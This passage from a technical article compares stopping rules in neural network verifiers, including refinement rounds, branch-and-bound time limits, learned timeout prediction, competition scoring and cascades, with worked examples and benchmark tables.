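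Their method, DeepMIP, measures the smallest error over the whole region and subtracts it from the bound. Here the error is

(x1 + 2) − x7 = 2 − max(|x1|, |x2|),

which is never less than 1. Subtracting 1 gives x7 ≤ x1 + 1, and so x7 ≤ 2, the true maximum.

DeepMIP uses a mixed-integer programming solver to bound the error at each step of back-substitution. Zelazny and colleagues report that it proves more than other methods based on back-substitution, but the solver adds to the runtime.

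This kind of refinement can stop once the shifted bound equals the true value at one input. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, x7 equals x1 + 1, so shifting the bound x1 + 1 any further would make it false. A line with a different slope might still give a lower number.

The solver can also stop before it finds the smallest error. If it has proved only that the error is at least 0.6, the verifier can subtract 0.6. The resulting bound of 2.4 is looser than 2 but is enough to prove that x7 is below 2.5.

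### Searching only where a counterexample could be

Another approach, used in the tool DeepSRGR (Yang et al., 2021), refines the bounds only in the part of the region where the property could still fail. When DeepPoly cannot prove a property, DeepSRGR assumes the property is false, uses linear programming to tighten the neurons' bounds under that assumption, and runs DeepPoly again with the new bounds. If the assumption becomes impossible, the property is proved. Otherwise the tool repeats the process, up to a maximum number of rounds.

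A simplified version that tightens only the inputs shows how this works. DeepPoly proves that x11 ≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 ≤ 5.5, which isn't enough to prove x11 < 5.2. Any input with x11 ≥ 5.2 would need x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 1.2, and so x1 ≥ 0.7 and x2 ≥ 0.4. In this smaller box, x3 is at least 1.1 and x4 is at most 0.6, so x5 is always larger than x6. Then x7 and x8 are both positive, and x11 equals 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 1, which is at most 5. This contradicts x11 ≥ 5.2, so no counterexample exists.

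The property x11 < 5.01 takes two rounds:

| Round | Where a counterexample could be | Upper bound on x11 there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1 ≥ −1, x2 ≥ −1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | x1 ≥ 0.51, x2 ≥ 0.02 | 5.019 |
| 2 | x1 ≥ 0.995, x2 ≥ 0.995 | 5 |

With a limit of one round, the answer would be "unknown". The second round lowers the bound by only 0.019, but that is enough to complete the proof. The proof succeeds once the bound passes the value the property needs, and the size of a round's improvement is a poor guide to whether that round will achieve this.

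The property x11 < 5 is false because the input x1 = x2 = 1 gives exactly 5. This input stays in the box after every round, so refinement can never produce a contradiction. The process would go on forever unless a limit stopped it or the verifier tried that input and identified it as a counterexample.

### Partial multi-neuron relaxation

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, combine several of these ideas in one loop. Their method, PMNR, adds bounds that involve two or three neurons at once. For x5 and x6, such a bound could be

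(x5 − 0.5·x3) + (x6 − 0.5·x4) ≤ 1.

The separate upper lines allow each bracket to be as large as 1, so they allow a sum of 2. To get the tighter constant, PMNR can consider the four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. In this example, the sum equals x1, −x1, x2 or −x2, depending on the combination, so it is never more than 1. The new bound again gives x7 ≤ 2.

The number of these bounds grows quickly with the size of the group. Two neurons need 4 sign combinations, three need 20 and four need 72. PMNR therefore selects only two or three neurons per round, using a score that estimates how much they loosen the output bound.

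Each round starts with DeepPoly, adds the new multi-neuron bounds and then solves linear programs to tighten the numeric bounds. The loop ends when one of three things happens:

- The bounds contradict each other, which shows that no counterexample exists.
- A round revises no numeric bound.
- The loop has completed n rounds.

Every round must return bounds at least as tight as those it started with, so the last bounds are always the tightest. With gradient steps on slopes, an earlier step may give tighter bounds than the last one.

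In the paper's worked example, DeepPoly computes a lower bound of −0.15 on the output, slightly below the 0 needed for a proof. PMNR raises the bound to 0.1, which completes the proof by contradiction.

### How much do the extra rounds help?

Shmuel and Katz added PMNR to Marabou, a complete verifier that normally calls DeepPoly to tighten its bounds. They replaced only the first DeepPoly call with PMNR, because running PMNR after every case split would have taken too long. They tested this on 344 robustness queries for six fully connected MNIST networks with various activation functions, and limited each query to 14,100 seconds (nearly four hours).

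With n = 10, PMNR solved 49% more queries than the original Marabou, and its average runtime was 17% lower. Shmuel and Katz also varied the stopping rule by setting n to 1, and tested several other versions of the method:

| First round of bound tightening | Queries solved | Average seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly (original Marabou) | 202 | 751 |
| PMNR, n = 1 | 298 | 451 |
| PMNR, n = 10 | 301 | 619 |
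| PMNR with randomly chosen neurons | 273 | 261 |
| Multi-neuron bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 |
| Repeated linear programs without multi-neuron bounds | 194 | 168 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first round of refinement. One round solved 96 more queries than DeepPoly, and allowing up to nine more rounds added only three. Two of these were on a network with 14 hidden layers and one was on a network with eight. The extra rounds did not change the number solved on the other four networks.

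Repetition alone does not explain the gain either, because the version in the last row used the same stopping rule without multi-neuron bounds and solved slightly fewer queries than the original Marabou. Choosing the right neurons also mattered more than the number of rounds, since choosing them at random solved 28 fewer queries. Adding multi-neuron bounds almost everywhere did far worse overall because the verifier often ran out of time. But it solved all 36 queries on one network where PMNR solved 29, so a tighter relaxation can occasionally be worth a much longer runtime.

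The runtimes are harder to compare because each average covers only the queries that the version solved, so a version that solves additional hard queries can look slower. If the three extra queries at n = 10 had each taken the full 14,100 seconds, they alone would have raised the average from 451 to 587 seconds. The comparison is fairer on the smallest of the Leaky ReLU networks with 100 neurons per layer, where both settings solved all 100 queries. The extra rounds raised Marabou's average runtime on that network from 49 to 67 seconds, an increase of 37%.

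On these benchmarks, one round is a sensible default, with more rounds reserved for queries that remain unsolved. The experiment tested no setting between 1 and 10 rounds, so two or three might have been enough to solve the three extra queries.

### What each reason for stopping shows

Once the verifier proves a property, further refinement is pointless, at least for that property, even if the bound is loose. For example, the verifier might compute a lower bound of 0.001 for an output difference that never falls below 5, but a tighter bound wouldn't change the verdict.

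If each round is deterministic and depends only on the current bounds, the verifier can stop after a round that changes no bound, because later rounds would change nothing either. This resembles the stability argument for program loops, and it fails if anything else varies between rounds. If neurons are chosen at random, the next round may pick a more useful pair. An optimiser that changes its slopes or step size can improve the bound after an iteration that brought no improvement.

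When a procedure cannot improve a bound any further, a different relaxation may still improve it. For example, slope optimisation cannot improve on its initial bound of x7 ≤ 3, while a single multi-neuron bound gives x7 ≤ 2.

An improvement below the tolerance is weaker evidence. The slopes may be close to the best ones, but the steps may instead be too large or have become too small. As with convergence tests inside a single back-substitution, the recent bounds don't show which is the case.

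Running the network on actual inputs can limit how much further refinement could improve the bound. In the slope example with steps of 0.3, the best lower bound on x7 − x1 was −0.2. The input x1 = x2 = 0 gives a difference of 0, so no valid lower bound can be above 0, and further refinement can raise the bound by at most 0.2. If that gap were smaller than any improvement the user cared about, stopping would be justified regardless of the optimiser's progress. A large gap is less informative, because the bound may be loose or the verifier may not have tried the input with the smallest difference.

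A verifier that runs out of budget may stop while the bound is still improving quickly. If it reports "unknown" for this reason, it is useful to also record the last bound and its recent rate of improvement. If the bound was −0.01 and still rising, giving the same method more time is a reasonable next step. If the bound had been stuck at −5 for many iterations, different step sizes, a tighter relaxation or case splitting may work better.

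## When should a verifier that splits the problem give up?

Branch and bound can settle any property of a ReLU network if it runs long enough, but each further level of splitting can double the number of cases. Verifiers tend to need only seconds or minutes for most of the problems they can solve, and to spend most of their time on problems they never solve. Giving up well before the time limit therefore often loses few proofs and frees time for other problems or a different method.

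### Splitting the small network

Branch and bound starts with an ordinary bound on the whole region. If this bound is too loose for a proof, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. In each case the neuron's ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. The verifier bounds both cases, discards any case it can prove, and splits the others on another neuron. The proof is complete when no cases are left.

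In the example network, neither full back-substitution nor slope optimisation can prove x7 < 2.5, but two splits are enough:

| Case | Upper expression for x7 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Whole region | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| x3 < 0 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 |
| x3 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| x3 ≥ 0 and x4 < 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |

The first split settles the case x3 < 0, but the bound for the whole region stays at 3 because it is the largest bound among the cases. The second split lowers it to 2, the true maximum. A convergence test with patience 1 on the overall bound would have stopped after the first split, even though half of the work was already done. An increase in the share of settled cases can therefore indicate progress even when the overall bound hasn't changed.

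Whether a split helps also depends on which neuron the verifier chooses. To prove x11 < 5.2, the verifier can split on x8. If x8 ≥ 0, then x11 equals 2·x5 + 1, which is at most 5. If x8 < 0, then x11 equals x7 + 1, which is at most 4. Both bounds are below 5.2, so one split completes the proof. Splitting on x3 instead leaves a case with an upper bound of 5.5, which is no better than before.

Verifiers use heuristics to choose which neuron to split. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's top few candidates and computes bounds for each before choosing. On a small CIFAR10 network, Wang and colleagues found that FSB reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

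Splitting n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, more than a billion for n = 30. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, each case is a linear program that it can solve exactly. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, but on hard problems the verifier reaches its time limit long before it has split them all.

### A few tight bounds or many quick ones

A verifier can spend its time on tightening the bound for each case or on splitting into more cases. Tighter bounds settle cases sooner, so fewer splits are needed. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. They assume that every case needs the same number of splits, so a tree with d levels of splitting has 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 cases to bound:

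| Bounding method | Time per case | Levels needed | Cases bounded | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 ms | 12 | 8,191 | 8.2 s |
| Medium | 10 ms | 8 | 511 | 5.1 s |
| Slow | 1 s | 5 | 63 | 63 s |

With a limit of six seconds, only the medium method finishes. Since each level of splitting doubles the number of cases, a method that takes ten times as long per case needs about 3.3 fewer levels to match the total runtime. The same calculation applies to the number of slope iterations a verifier runs on each case.

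Wang and colleagues' comparison of complete verifiers gives real numbers for this trade-off. The four methods below all used BaBSR to choose neurons, on 100 properties of the same CIFAR10 network with a limit of one hour:

| How the verifier bounds each case | Average cases | Average seconds | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
| Active Set, a tighter relaxation on GPUs | 12,005 | 382 | 7% |
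| BDD+, a quicker relaxation on GPUs | 195,480 | 808 | 20% |
| β-CROWN | 509,609 | 226 | 6% |

The best bound is not always the tightest or the quickest. Active Set took about eight times as long per case as BDD+ but finished in half the time because it needed far fewer cases. β-CROWN needed the most cases but finished sooner than both because it spent less than half a millisecond on each. The results for the other methods come from their own developers, so hardware differences affect the times, and the count for linear programs is low partly because many runs timed out.

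Doing more work on each case can reduce total runtime even in a fast verifier. In 2025, the developers of α,β-CROWN added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that are already settled and tightens the bounds of hidden neurons. The developers reported that it cut both problem size and total runtime by over 50% on proofs about the stability of neural network controllers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

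### Stopping β-CROWN early

A split tells the verifier more than that one ReLU is linear. It also rules out part of the input region, and plain back-substitution cannot use this. Suppose that we want an upper bound on x2 + x6 in the case x3 < 0. The upper line for x6 gives

x2 + x6 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1,

which is at most 2 on the whole square. But x1 + x2 is negative in this case, so the sum is actually below 1.

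β-CROWN adds −β·x3 to the right-hand side, with β ≥ 0. This term is never negative when x3 < 0, so the upper bound remains valid. With β = 0.5, the terms in x1 and x2 cancel and the bound becomes 1. β-CROWN finds good values of β by gradient steps, together with the slopes of the relaxations. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so these steps can stop before they converge.

The outer loop can also stop early and return the smallest lower bound among the cases. If splitting gives a case a worse bound than it had before, the verifier can keep the old bound, so further splitting never loosens the result. Stopping β-CROWN early turns a complete verifier into an incomplete one whose precision depends on how long it runs.

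Wang and colleagues tested it in this role on 1,000 images per network. In the table, the attack limit is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the largest share any sound verifier could prove.

| Network | DeepPoly | β-CROWN | Attack limit | β-CROWN, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 16.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% | 102 |
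| MNIST ConvSmall | 15.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 7.0 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 71.1% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 3.1 |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 42.1% | 51.6% | 55.0% | 15.3 |
| CIFAR10 ResNet | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 1.6 |

On MNIST ConvSmall, a few seconds of splitting closed nearly all of the gap between DeepPoly and the attack limit. On the much smaller 5×100 network, a large gap remained even after far more time.

Stopping early also compared well with running a slower relaxation to convergence. On two adversarially trained networks, Wang and colleagues gave β-CROWN three minutes per bound. SDP-FO, a method based on semidefinite programming, took 178 minutes on average, and its bounds were looser on all 100 test images.

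### How many more proofs does a longer limit give?

In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, β-CROWN with FSB and a one-hour limit solved over 90% of the properties within ten seconds on each of the three CIFAR10 networks. On the Base network, 3 of the 100 properties timed out. Those three runs took 10,800 seconds, or 91% of the runtime for all 100 properties.

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, measured the effect of the limit directly by running α,β-CROWN with three different limits. Six of their seven networks were not trained to be easy to verify. The seventh, a ResNet, was. The undecided share is the attack limit minus the share proved at 2,000 seconds:

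| Network | ε | Proved in 10 s | Proved in 30 s | Proved in 2,000 s | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 0.026 | 33% | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| MNIST 5×200 | 0.015 | 46% | 49% | 50% | 46% |
| MNIST 8×100 | 0.026 | 23% | 28% | 28% | 58% |
| MNIST 8×200 | 0.015 | 35% | 36% | 37% | 54% |
| MNIST 6×500 | 0.035 | 41% | 43% | 44% | 50% |
| CIFAR10 CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 34% | 40% | 42% | 20% |
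| CIFAR10 ResNet | 8/255 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

Raising the time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of images proved by zero to five percentage points. On the 8×100 network, it raised the average runtime from 20 to 930 seconds per image without adding a percentage point. Even on 5×100, where the gain was largest, the verifier ran for about five and a half more hours per additional proof.

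Liao and colleagues point out that the number of cases a verifier can process grows only in proportion to the time limit, while the number it needs to process can grow exponentially. If every case takes equally long, a limit 200 times longer lets it process 200 times as many cases, which adds fewer than eight levels to a full tree of splits.

Network size is a poor guide to when this happens. The ResNet has 107,496 ReLUs and no undecided images, while the 5×100 network has 500 ReLUs and half of its images are undecided. However, the ResNet, though easy to verify, classifies only 29% of images correctly.

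Changing the method can help much more than raising the time limit. Wang and colleagues proved 69.9% of images on the 5×100 network in an average of 102 seconds. Liao and colleagues, who say they used the same ε, proved 40% in an average of 1,026 seconds. The test images may differ, but the gap is probably mainly because Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget tightening the hidden neurons' bounds with mixed-integer programming before splitting. Liao and colleagues note that this approach does not scale beyond small networks.

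The Hybrid MILP verifier therefore gives up on branch and bound early. It runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds on small networks or 30 on larger ones, then uses mixed-integer programming on the images still undecided. To keep this fast, it treats only a few important ReLUs exactly for each neuron it bounds and relaxes the rest. On the six hard networks, it left 8% to 15% of images undecided and averaged 46 to about 420 seconds per image. Most of the 2,000 seconds in the original runs would therefore have been better spent on another method.

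Alternatives to α,β-CROWN are not always better. With a limit of 10,000 seconds on 5×100, a full mixed-integer encoding proved 40% of images, the same share as α,β-CROWN. Marabou proved 28%. Another complete verifier, nnenum, proved 49% but took nearly 5,000 seconds per image.

Timeouts are also common on some networks trained for verification. Ladner and colleagues include results for six such networks, on which α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, spending about 830 hours without reaching a verdict. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network and ε, so a limit that works well for one network may waste a lot of time on another.

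### Predicting a timeout

A verifier can try to predict which runs will fail and stop them early, instead of setting a shorter time limit for every problem. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) presents a method that checks each run every 10 seconds. If a classifier predicts with high confidence that the run will not finish within 600 seconds, the method ends it and returns "unknown".

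Some of the classifier's input features are fixed before splitting begins, such as the initial bounds, the number of unstable neurons and how close an attack came to finding a counterexample. Others change during the run, such as the number of cases, the share already settled, the depth of the tree, the current overall bounds and the time taken by the latest batch of cases.

For α,β-CROWN, the number of cases and the current lower bound were the most useful features overall. The initial bounds helped mainly at early checks. The number of unstable neurons had little influence, probably because 600 seconds was too short to explore the whole tree.

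Each check uses its own random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees (here 200). Kaulen and colleagues trained the forests on earlier runs from the same benchmark and verifier, labelled by whether they finished in time. The user sets a confidence threshold θ, and the method ends a run only if the predicted probability of a timeout exceeds θ.

They tested θ = 0.99 on α,β-CROWN and two other branch-and-bound verifiers, VeriNet and Oval. Each cell gives the runtime saved, followed by the number of solvable problems lost:

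| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | Oval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 960 | 30%, 0 | 72%, 4 | 91%, 0 |
| MNIST 8×100 | 947 | 57%, 1 | 78%, 1 | 96%, 1 |
| MNIST Conv Big | 929 | 32%, 0 | 51%, 0 | 59%, 1 |
| MNIST Conv Small | 980 | 20%, 10 | 6%, 0 | 0%, 0 |
| CIFAR10 ResNet 2B | 703 | 72%, 0 | 54%, 0 | not run |
| Marabou | 500 | 95%, 1 | 88%, 8 | 91%, 2 |
| Oval21 | 500 | 85%, 3 | 74%, 3 | 81%, 2 |
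| ViT | 500 | 95%, 0 | not run | not run |
| SRI ResNet A | 500 | 93%, 1 | 86%, 0 | not run |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 80%, 1 | 51%, 0 | not run |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 69%, 0 | 34%, 2 | not run |

The average saving was 64%. Among runs that lasted beyond the first check, the method caught 84% of timeouts and wrongly ended 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. It did worst where it had few examples to learn from. On the Marabou benchmark, few problems were solved after the first ten seconds, and the method wrongly ended 53% of VeriNet's late successes. Timeouts were rare on Conv Small, and the method caught only 9% of Oval's.

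Lower thresholds save more time but lose more solutions. Adding up the results for α,β-CROWN over all 11 benchmarks gives:

| Threshold θ | GPU hours | Problems solved | Solutions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early termination | 325.8 | 5,785 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 71.4 | 5,768 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 48.9 | 5,744 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 5,625 | 160 |

At θ = 0.99, the method saves about 15 GPU hours for each solution it loses. Lowering θ from 0.99 to 0.9 saves 56 minutes for each additional solution lost, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 saves only 7 minutes for each. A θ near 0.99 therefore suits someone willing to use an hour of GPU time to solve one more problem.

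A much simpler rule, a fixed ten-second limit, would have done nearly as well on some benchmarks. On Marabou, the three verifiers solved only 11 to 15 problems each after the first ten seconds. The limit would have lost those solutions but used at most 1.4 GPU hours, while α,β-CROWN with the classifier used 2.5 hours and lost one solution.

These savings come from replaying recorded runs and leave out the time needed to collect training data. Each forest was trained on four fifths of a benchmark's problems, all run to completion or to the full limit. If a user had to run those problems first and could stop only the remaining fifth early, a 64% saving would shrink to about 13%. The method therefore suits many similar problems best, such as repeated tests of one network. Training each classifier takes a fraction of a second.

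König's *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025) reports nearly the same savings and concludes that it is possible to predict whether a run will time out, but not exactly how long it will take. Predicting timeouts is enough to decide when to give up.

### What the competition rewards

In VNN-COMP, the people who propose a benchmark set the time limit for each problem. The limits for one benchmark may add up to at most six hours under the 2026 rules, although two benchmarks exceeded this. Benchmarks with many problems therefore tend to have short limits:

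| Benchmark | Problems | Limit per problem |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| CIFAR100 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 seconds |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 20 minutes on average |

Across all 3,618 problems, the average limit was about two and a half minutes.

Ladner and colleagues explain that neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition gave a bonus for speed. A proof earns the same points whenever it is found within the time limit, and verifiers cannot carry unused time over to another problem. The kind of early termination that saved 64% of runtime would therefore gain no points and could lose some. Switching methods partway through a problem can still help.

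The scoring also makes some proofs far more valuable than others. On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share. If the best tool solves every problem, each solution is worth 5.6 points on VGGNet16 and 0.09 on safeNLP. Tool developers therefore have good reason to improve how their tools use a 20-minute limit, even for a handful of problems.

SuperSimple, a 2026 competition entrant, never splits the problem. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if these fail. It finished ninth of 13 tools. The competition is a hard test for such a verifier because some benchmarks, including CIFAR100, leave out problems that plain CROWN can prove. On an unfiltered set of images, a verifier that never splits would usually solve a larger share.

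## Is a fixed budget better than a convergence test?

For back-substitution, a fixed depth limit is usually better than a convergence test, because a bound's recent improvement doesn't reliably predict how much the remaining layers will improve it. Convergence tests work better for repeated refinement, although they still need a cap on the number of rounds. A cascade is often better than either method alone. It runs a short pass on every problem, then runs the full calculation only on the problems that the short pass leaves unresolved.

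Any of these rules can be combined with the exact tests, which stop work on a neuron once it is stable and on a property once it is proved. The choice between a budget and a convergence test therefore affects only neurons that are still unstable and properties that are still unproved.

### The case for a fixed budget

The strongest argument for a fixed budget is that users know the amount of computation in advance. A depth limit fixes the number of matrix products, and a limit of T iterations of slope optimisation adds T full backward passes to DeepPoly, as Le and colleagues note. But a convergence test with the same cap has the same worst case, so the fixed budget only helps users predict the typical amount of computation.

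A fixed budget also gives every problem in a batch the same number of iterations, which suits graphics processors because they are fastest when they treat many problems alike. According to MathWorks, α,β-CROWN processes 64 splits in parallel by default in MATLAB. Suppose that 63 of 64 problems converge after 10 iterations and the last one after 100. Running the whole batch until the last problem converges takes 6,400 iterations, counting each problem separately, when 730 would have been enough. A fixed limit of 20 reduces the total to 1,280, but the slow problem stops 80 iterations before it converges.

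The best response is to remove each problem from the batch as it finishes. According to the MathWorks documentation, the library's stopping function already returns a separate true or false value for each problem. Removing problems requires some copying. It also leaves the processor mostly idle when only one problem remains, so the verifier needs to add new problems as others finish. Branch and bound usually has plenty waiting.

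The third argument, repeatability, is a reason to limit iterations or layers instead of time. A limit of 20 iterations gives the same bounds on slow and fast machines, apart from rounding. A convergence test does too, unless an improvement is so close to the tolerance that rounding decides whether refinement stops. A limit in seconds gives different bounds on different machines.

Even a crude time limit can work well. In *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, a 30-second limit had little effect on the number of neurons that the solver proved stable. Without early stopping, some layers took more than four hours. The test covered only one problem, and the method uses mixed-integer programming instead of back-substitution.

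### The case for a convergence test

A convergence test adapts the number of iterations to the problem. A fixed limit of 20 iterations wastes 15 of them on a problem whose slopes settle after five, and it stops too early on a problem whose bounds are still improving at the twentieth.

However, a bound's recent improvement does not always indicate whether further refinement will be useful. In back-substitution, a bound can stay unchanged until the input layer and then improve, as the upper bound on x11 does. In slope optimisation, a lower bound of −5 may improve steadily with no prospect of reaching zero, while a bound of −0.01 may need only one more small step.

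A more useful adaptive rule compares the rate of progress with the distance left to zero. Suppose the lower bound is −0.5, the last iteration raised it by 0.01 and 20 iterations remain. If the improvements don't grow, the bound can reach −0.3 at best, so the verifier may as well stop. If the bound were −0.1 instead, the same rate would be enough for a proof. The assumption that improvements don't grow is often reasonable for slope optimisation, although it can fail. It is a bad assumption for back-substitution. The learned termination rule of Kaulen and colleagues is similar but uses more information.

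Checking for convergence takes much less arithmetic than a matrix product, but it interrupts the calculation, as GPUPoly's stability test does. Neuton runs DeepPoly at 0.73 times the speed of auto_LiRPA. Singh and colleagues say Neuton can be slower than hand-written libraries because it evaluates stopping conditions in every iteration and because of how it handles sparse matrices, but they don't separate the two effects. A verifier can reduce the overhead by checking only every tenth iteration, which adds at most nine unnecessary iterations per problem.

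A bigger drawback of a convergence test is that it is harder to tune. It has a tolerance and a patience, so trying every combination of five values for each takes 25 runs, compared with five for a single limit. The right tolerance also depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 1,000 leaves every image's label unchanged but makes every output bound 1,000 times larger. An improvement of 0.0005 becomes 0.5, so a test with a tolerance of 0.001 would continue where it used to stop.

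Expressing the tolerance as a fraction of the remaining distance to zero solves the scaling problem for output differences, but not for hidden neurons, whose bounds have no target value. Another solution is to count any improvement as progress and set only the patience, as α,β-CROWN appears to do by default.

### What direct comparisons exist?

No published experiment seems to compare a fixed budget with a convergence test given equal compute, either for back-substitution or for slope optimisation. The closest is in *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), which compares one round of refinement with repeated rounds.

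They verified Decima, a neural network that decides which job a computing cluster should run next. The property was that users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by overstating the work involved. The network has 140 layers, counting affine and activation layers separately.

The tool vegas first runs DeepPoly forwards. It then assumes that the property is false, works backwards with linear programs to tighten the neurons' bounds, and runs DeepPoly again. One version stops after one round, while another repeats until a round makes no more neurons stable, which usually takes at most six rounds. If the property is still undecided, both versions call an exact solver, with a limit of one hour per problem.

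The last column of this table adds an hour for each unsolved problem, which the paper's own averages leave out:

| Problems | Refinement | Solved | Average seconds per solved problem | Total hours, with timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 jobs (66 problems) | none | 26 | 1,259 | 49.1 |
| | one round | 46 | 677 | 28.7 |
| | repeated | 49 | 777 | 27.6 |
| 10 jobs (232 problems) | none | 207 | 221 | 37.7 |
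| | one round | 224 | 206 | 20.8 |
| | repeated | 226 | 324 | 26.4 |

The first round brought most of the benefit, as it did when Shmuel and Katz compared limits of one and ten rounds. Repeating it solved five more problems. The repeated version is slower in both groups if only solved problems are counted. If timeouts are included, it is slightly faster on the 5-job problems because it avoided three timeouts.

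The better choice also depends on the time limit. The repeated version overtook the single round only at limits above about 1,000 seconds. When Wu and colleagues gave both versions two hours on the 23 problems still unsolved, the single round solved one and the repeated version solved four. They recommend repeating when computing resources are not a concern.

They also ran both versions without the exact solver, so that only the refinement could produce proofs. On 200 robustness problems for two MNIST networks, DeepPoly alone proved 55, one round proved 95 and repeated rounds proved 102. The seven extra proofs came with an 80% increase in the total time spent on solved problems, from 172 to 310 seconds.

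These results show that running more rounds proves somewhat more, but they don't show that a convergence test is the best way to choose the number of rounds. A fixed limit of six rounds might have proved about as much, while wasting some rounds on easy problems. The test could also have stopped too soon in some cases, because a round may tighten many bounds without making any neuron stable, and the tighter bounds may let the next round succeed.

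### A short pass first

A cascade spends its effort according to whether the property is still undecided, not according to how fast a bound is moving. Let t_short be the time for the short pass, t_full the time for the full pass, and v the fraction of problems that the short pass decides. The expected time per problem is

t_short + (1 − v)·t_full.

The cascade saves time whenever t_short is less than v·t_full. As an illustration, take a short pass of 2 seconds and a full pass of 10:

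| Fraction decided by the short pass (v) | Expected seconds with the cascade | Expected seconds with the full pass alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 10 |

When the short pass uses a depth limit, the break-even point depends on the number of layers in the network. By a count of matrix products, a short pass through two affine layers must decide at least 38% of the problems to be worthwhile on a network with ten equal layers, but only 12% on one with 34.

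The formula assumes that the full pass starts from scratch. With a depth limit it mostly has to, because most later layers built their expressions from looser relaxations. Slope optimisation can continue from the slopes it has reached, so the second stage takes only t_full − t_short, and the cascade amounts to a single full pass with a check for a proof partway through. With the same illustrative times, the expected time at v = 0.1 is then 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2 seconds, less than the full pass alone.

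Zelazny and colleagues, who already run one DeepPoly pass before DeepMIP, suggest going further and trying several methods in order of cost. Their measurements allow a rough estimate of what that would save. The last column applies the formula with α-CROWN as the short pass and DeepMIP as the full one:

| MNIST network | Proved by α-CROWN, of 1,000 | Seconds per image, α-CROWN | Seconds per image, DeepMIP | Estimated seconds per image, cascade |
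|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 207 | 38 | 302 | 277 |
| 9×100 | 223 | 88 | 452 | 439 |
| 6×200 | 349 | 93 | 801 | 614 |
| 9×200 | 308 | 257 | 1,121 | 1,033 |

The saving is 23% on one network and 3% to 8% on the others. It could be smaller in practice, because the images that α-CROWN proves are probably easier than average for DeepMIP too. A cascade needs a short pass that is fast and often succeeds, but α-CROWN proved at most 35% of the images here.

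The cascade proves everything that the full pass proves, unless it hits a time limit. The short pass is sound, so any property it proves holds. If it doesn't prove a property, the full pass runs as it would have alone and reaches the same verdict. Neither a depth limit nor a convergence test guarantees this by itself.

A time limit can break the guarantee. Suppose the limit is 11 seconds and a problem needs the full pass, which takes 10 seconds. The full pass would finish if run alone, but running a 2-second short pass first leaves only 9 seconds, so the verifier returns "unknown". Under a tight limit, a cascade is therefore safer with a very short first pass.

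Cascades also suit graphics processors because every problem within a stage gets the same amount of work, and the verifier has to regroup the problems only once, between the stages.

### How to choose a limit

A fixed limit is only as good as the trial behind it. The following procedure works for a depth limit:

1. Choose trial inputs at random from those that the network classifies correctly, and set aside a second group for confirmation.
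2. Run full back-substitution on the trial inputs at the ε of interest, and record which properties it proves.
3. Repeat with smaller limits, skipping odd values if the limit counts ReLU layers separately.
4. Take the smallest limit that keeps every proof. This is the saturation depth on the trial inputs.
5. Run this limit and full back-substitution on the second group, and compare the verdicts one by one.
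6. Start again whenever the network, the property or ε changes.

The confirmation step matters because the limit was chosen to fit the trial inputs. Kaulen and colleagues took the same precaution by always testing their learned rule on a part of the benchmark that it had not been trained on. They divided each benchmark into five parts, each with the same proportions of problems solved early, solved late and never solved.

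A limit that loses no proofs in a sample may still lose some on other properties. A limit that loses 3% of all proofs has about a one-in-twenty chance of losing none in a sample of 100. The chance is almost as high for a limit that loses 10% and a sample of 30. The sample size is the number of properties that full back-substitution proves, not the number of images tested, so a network with few proofs needs to be tested on many images.

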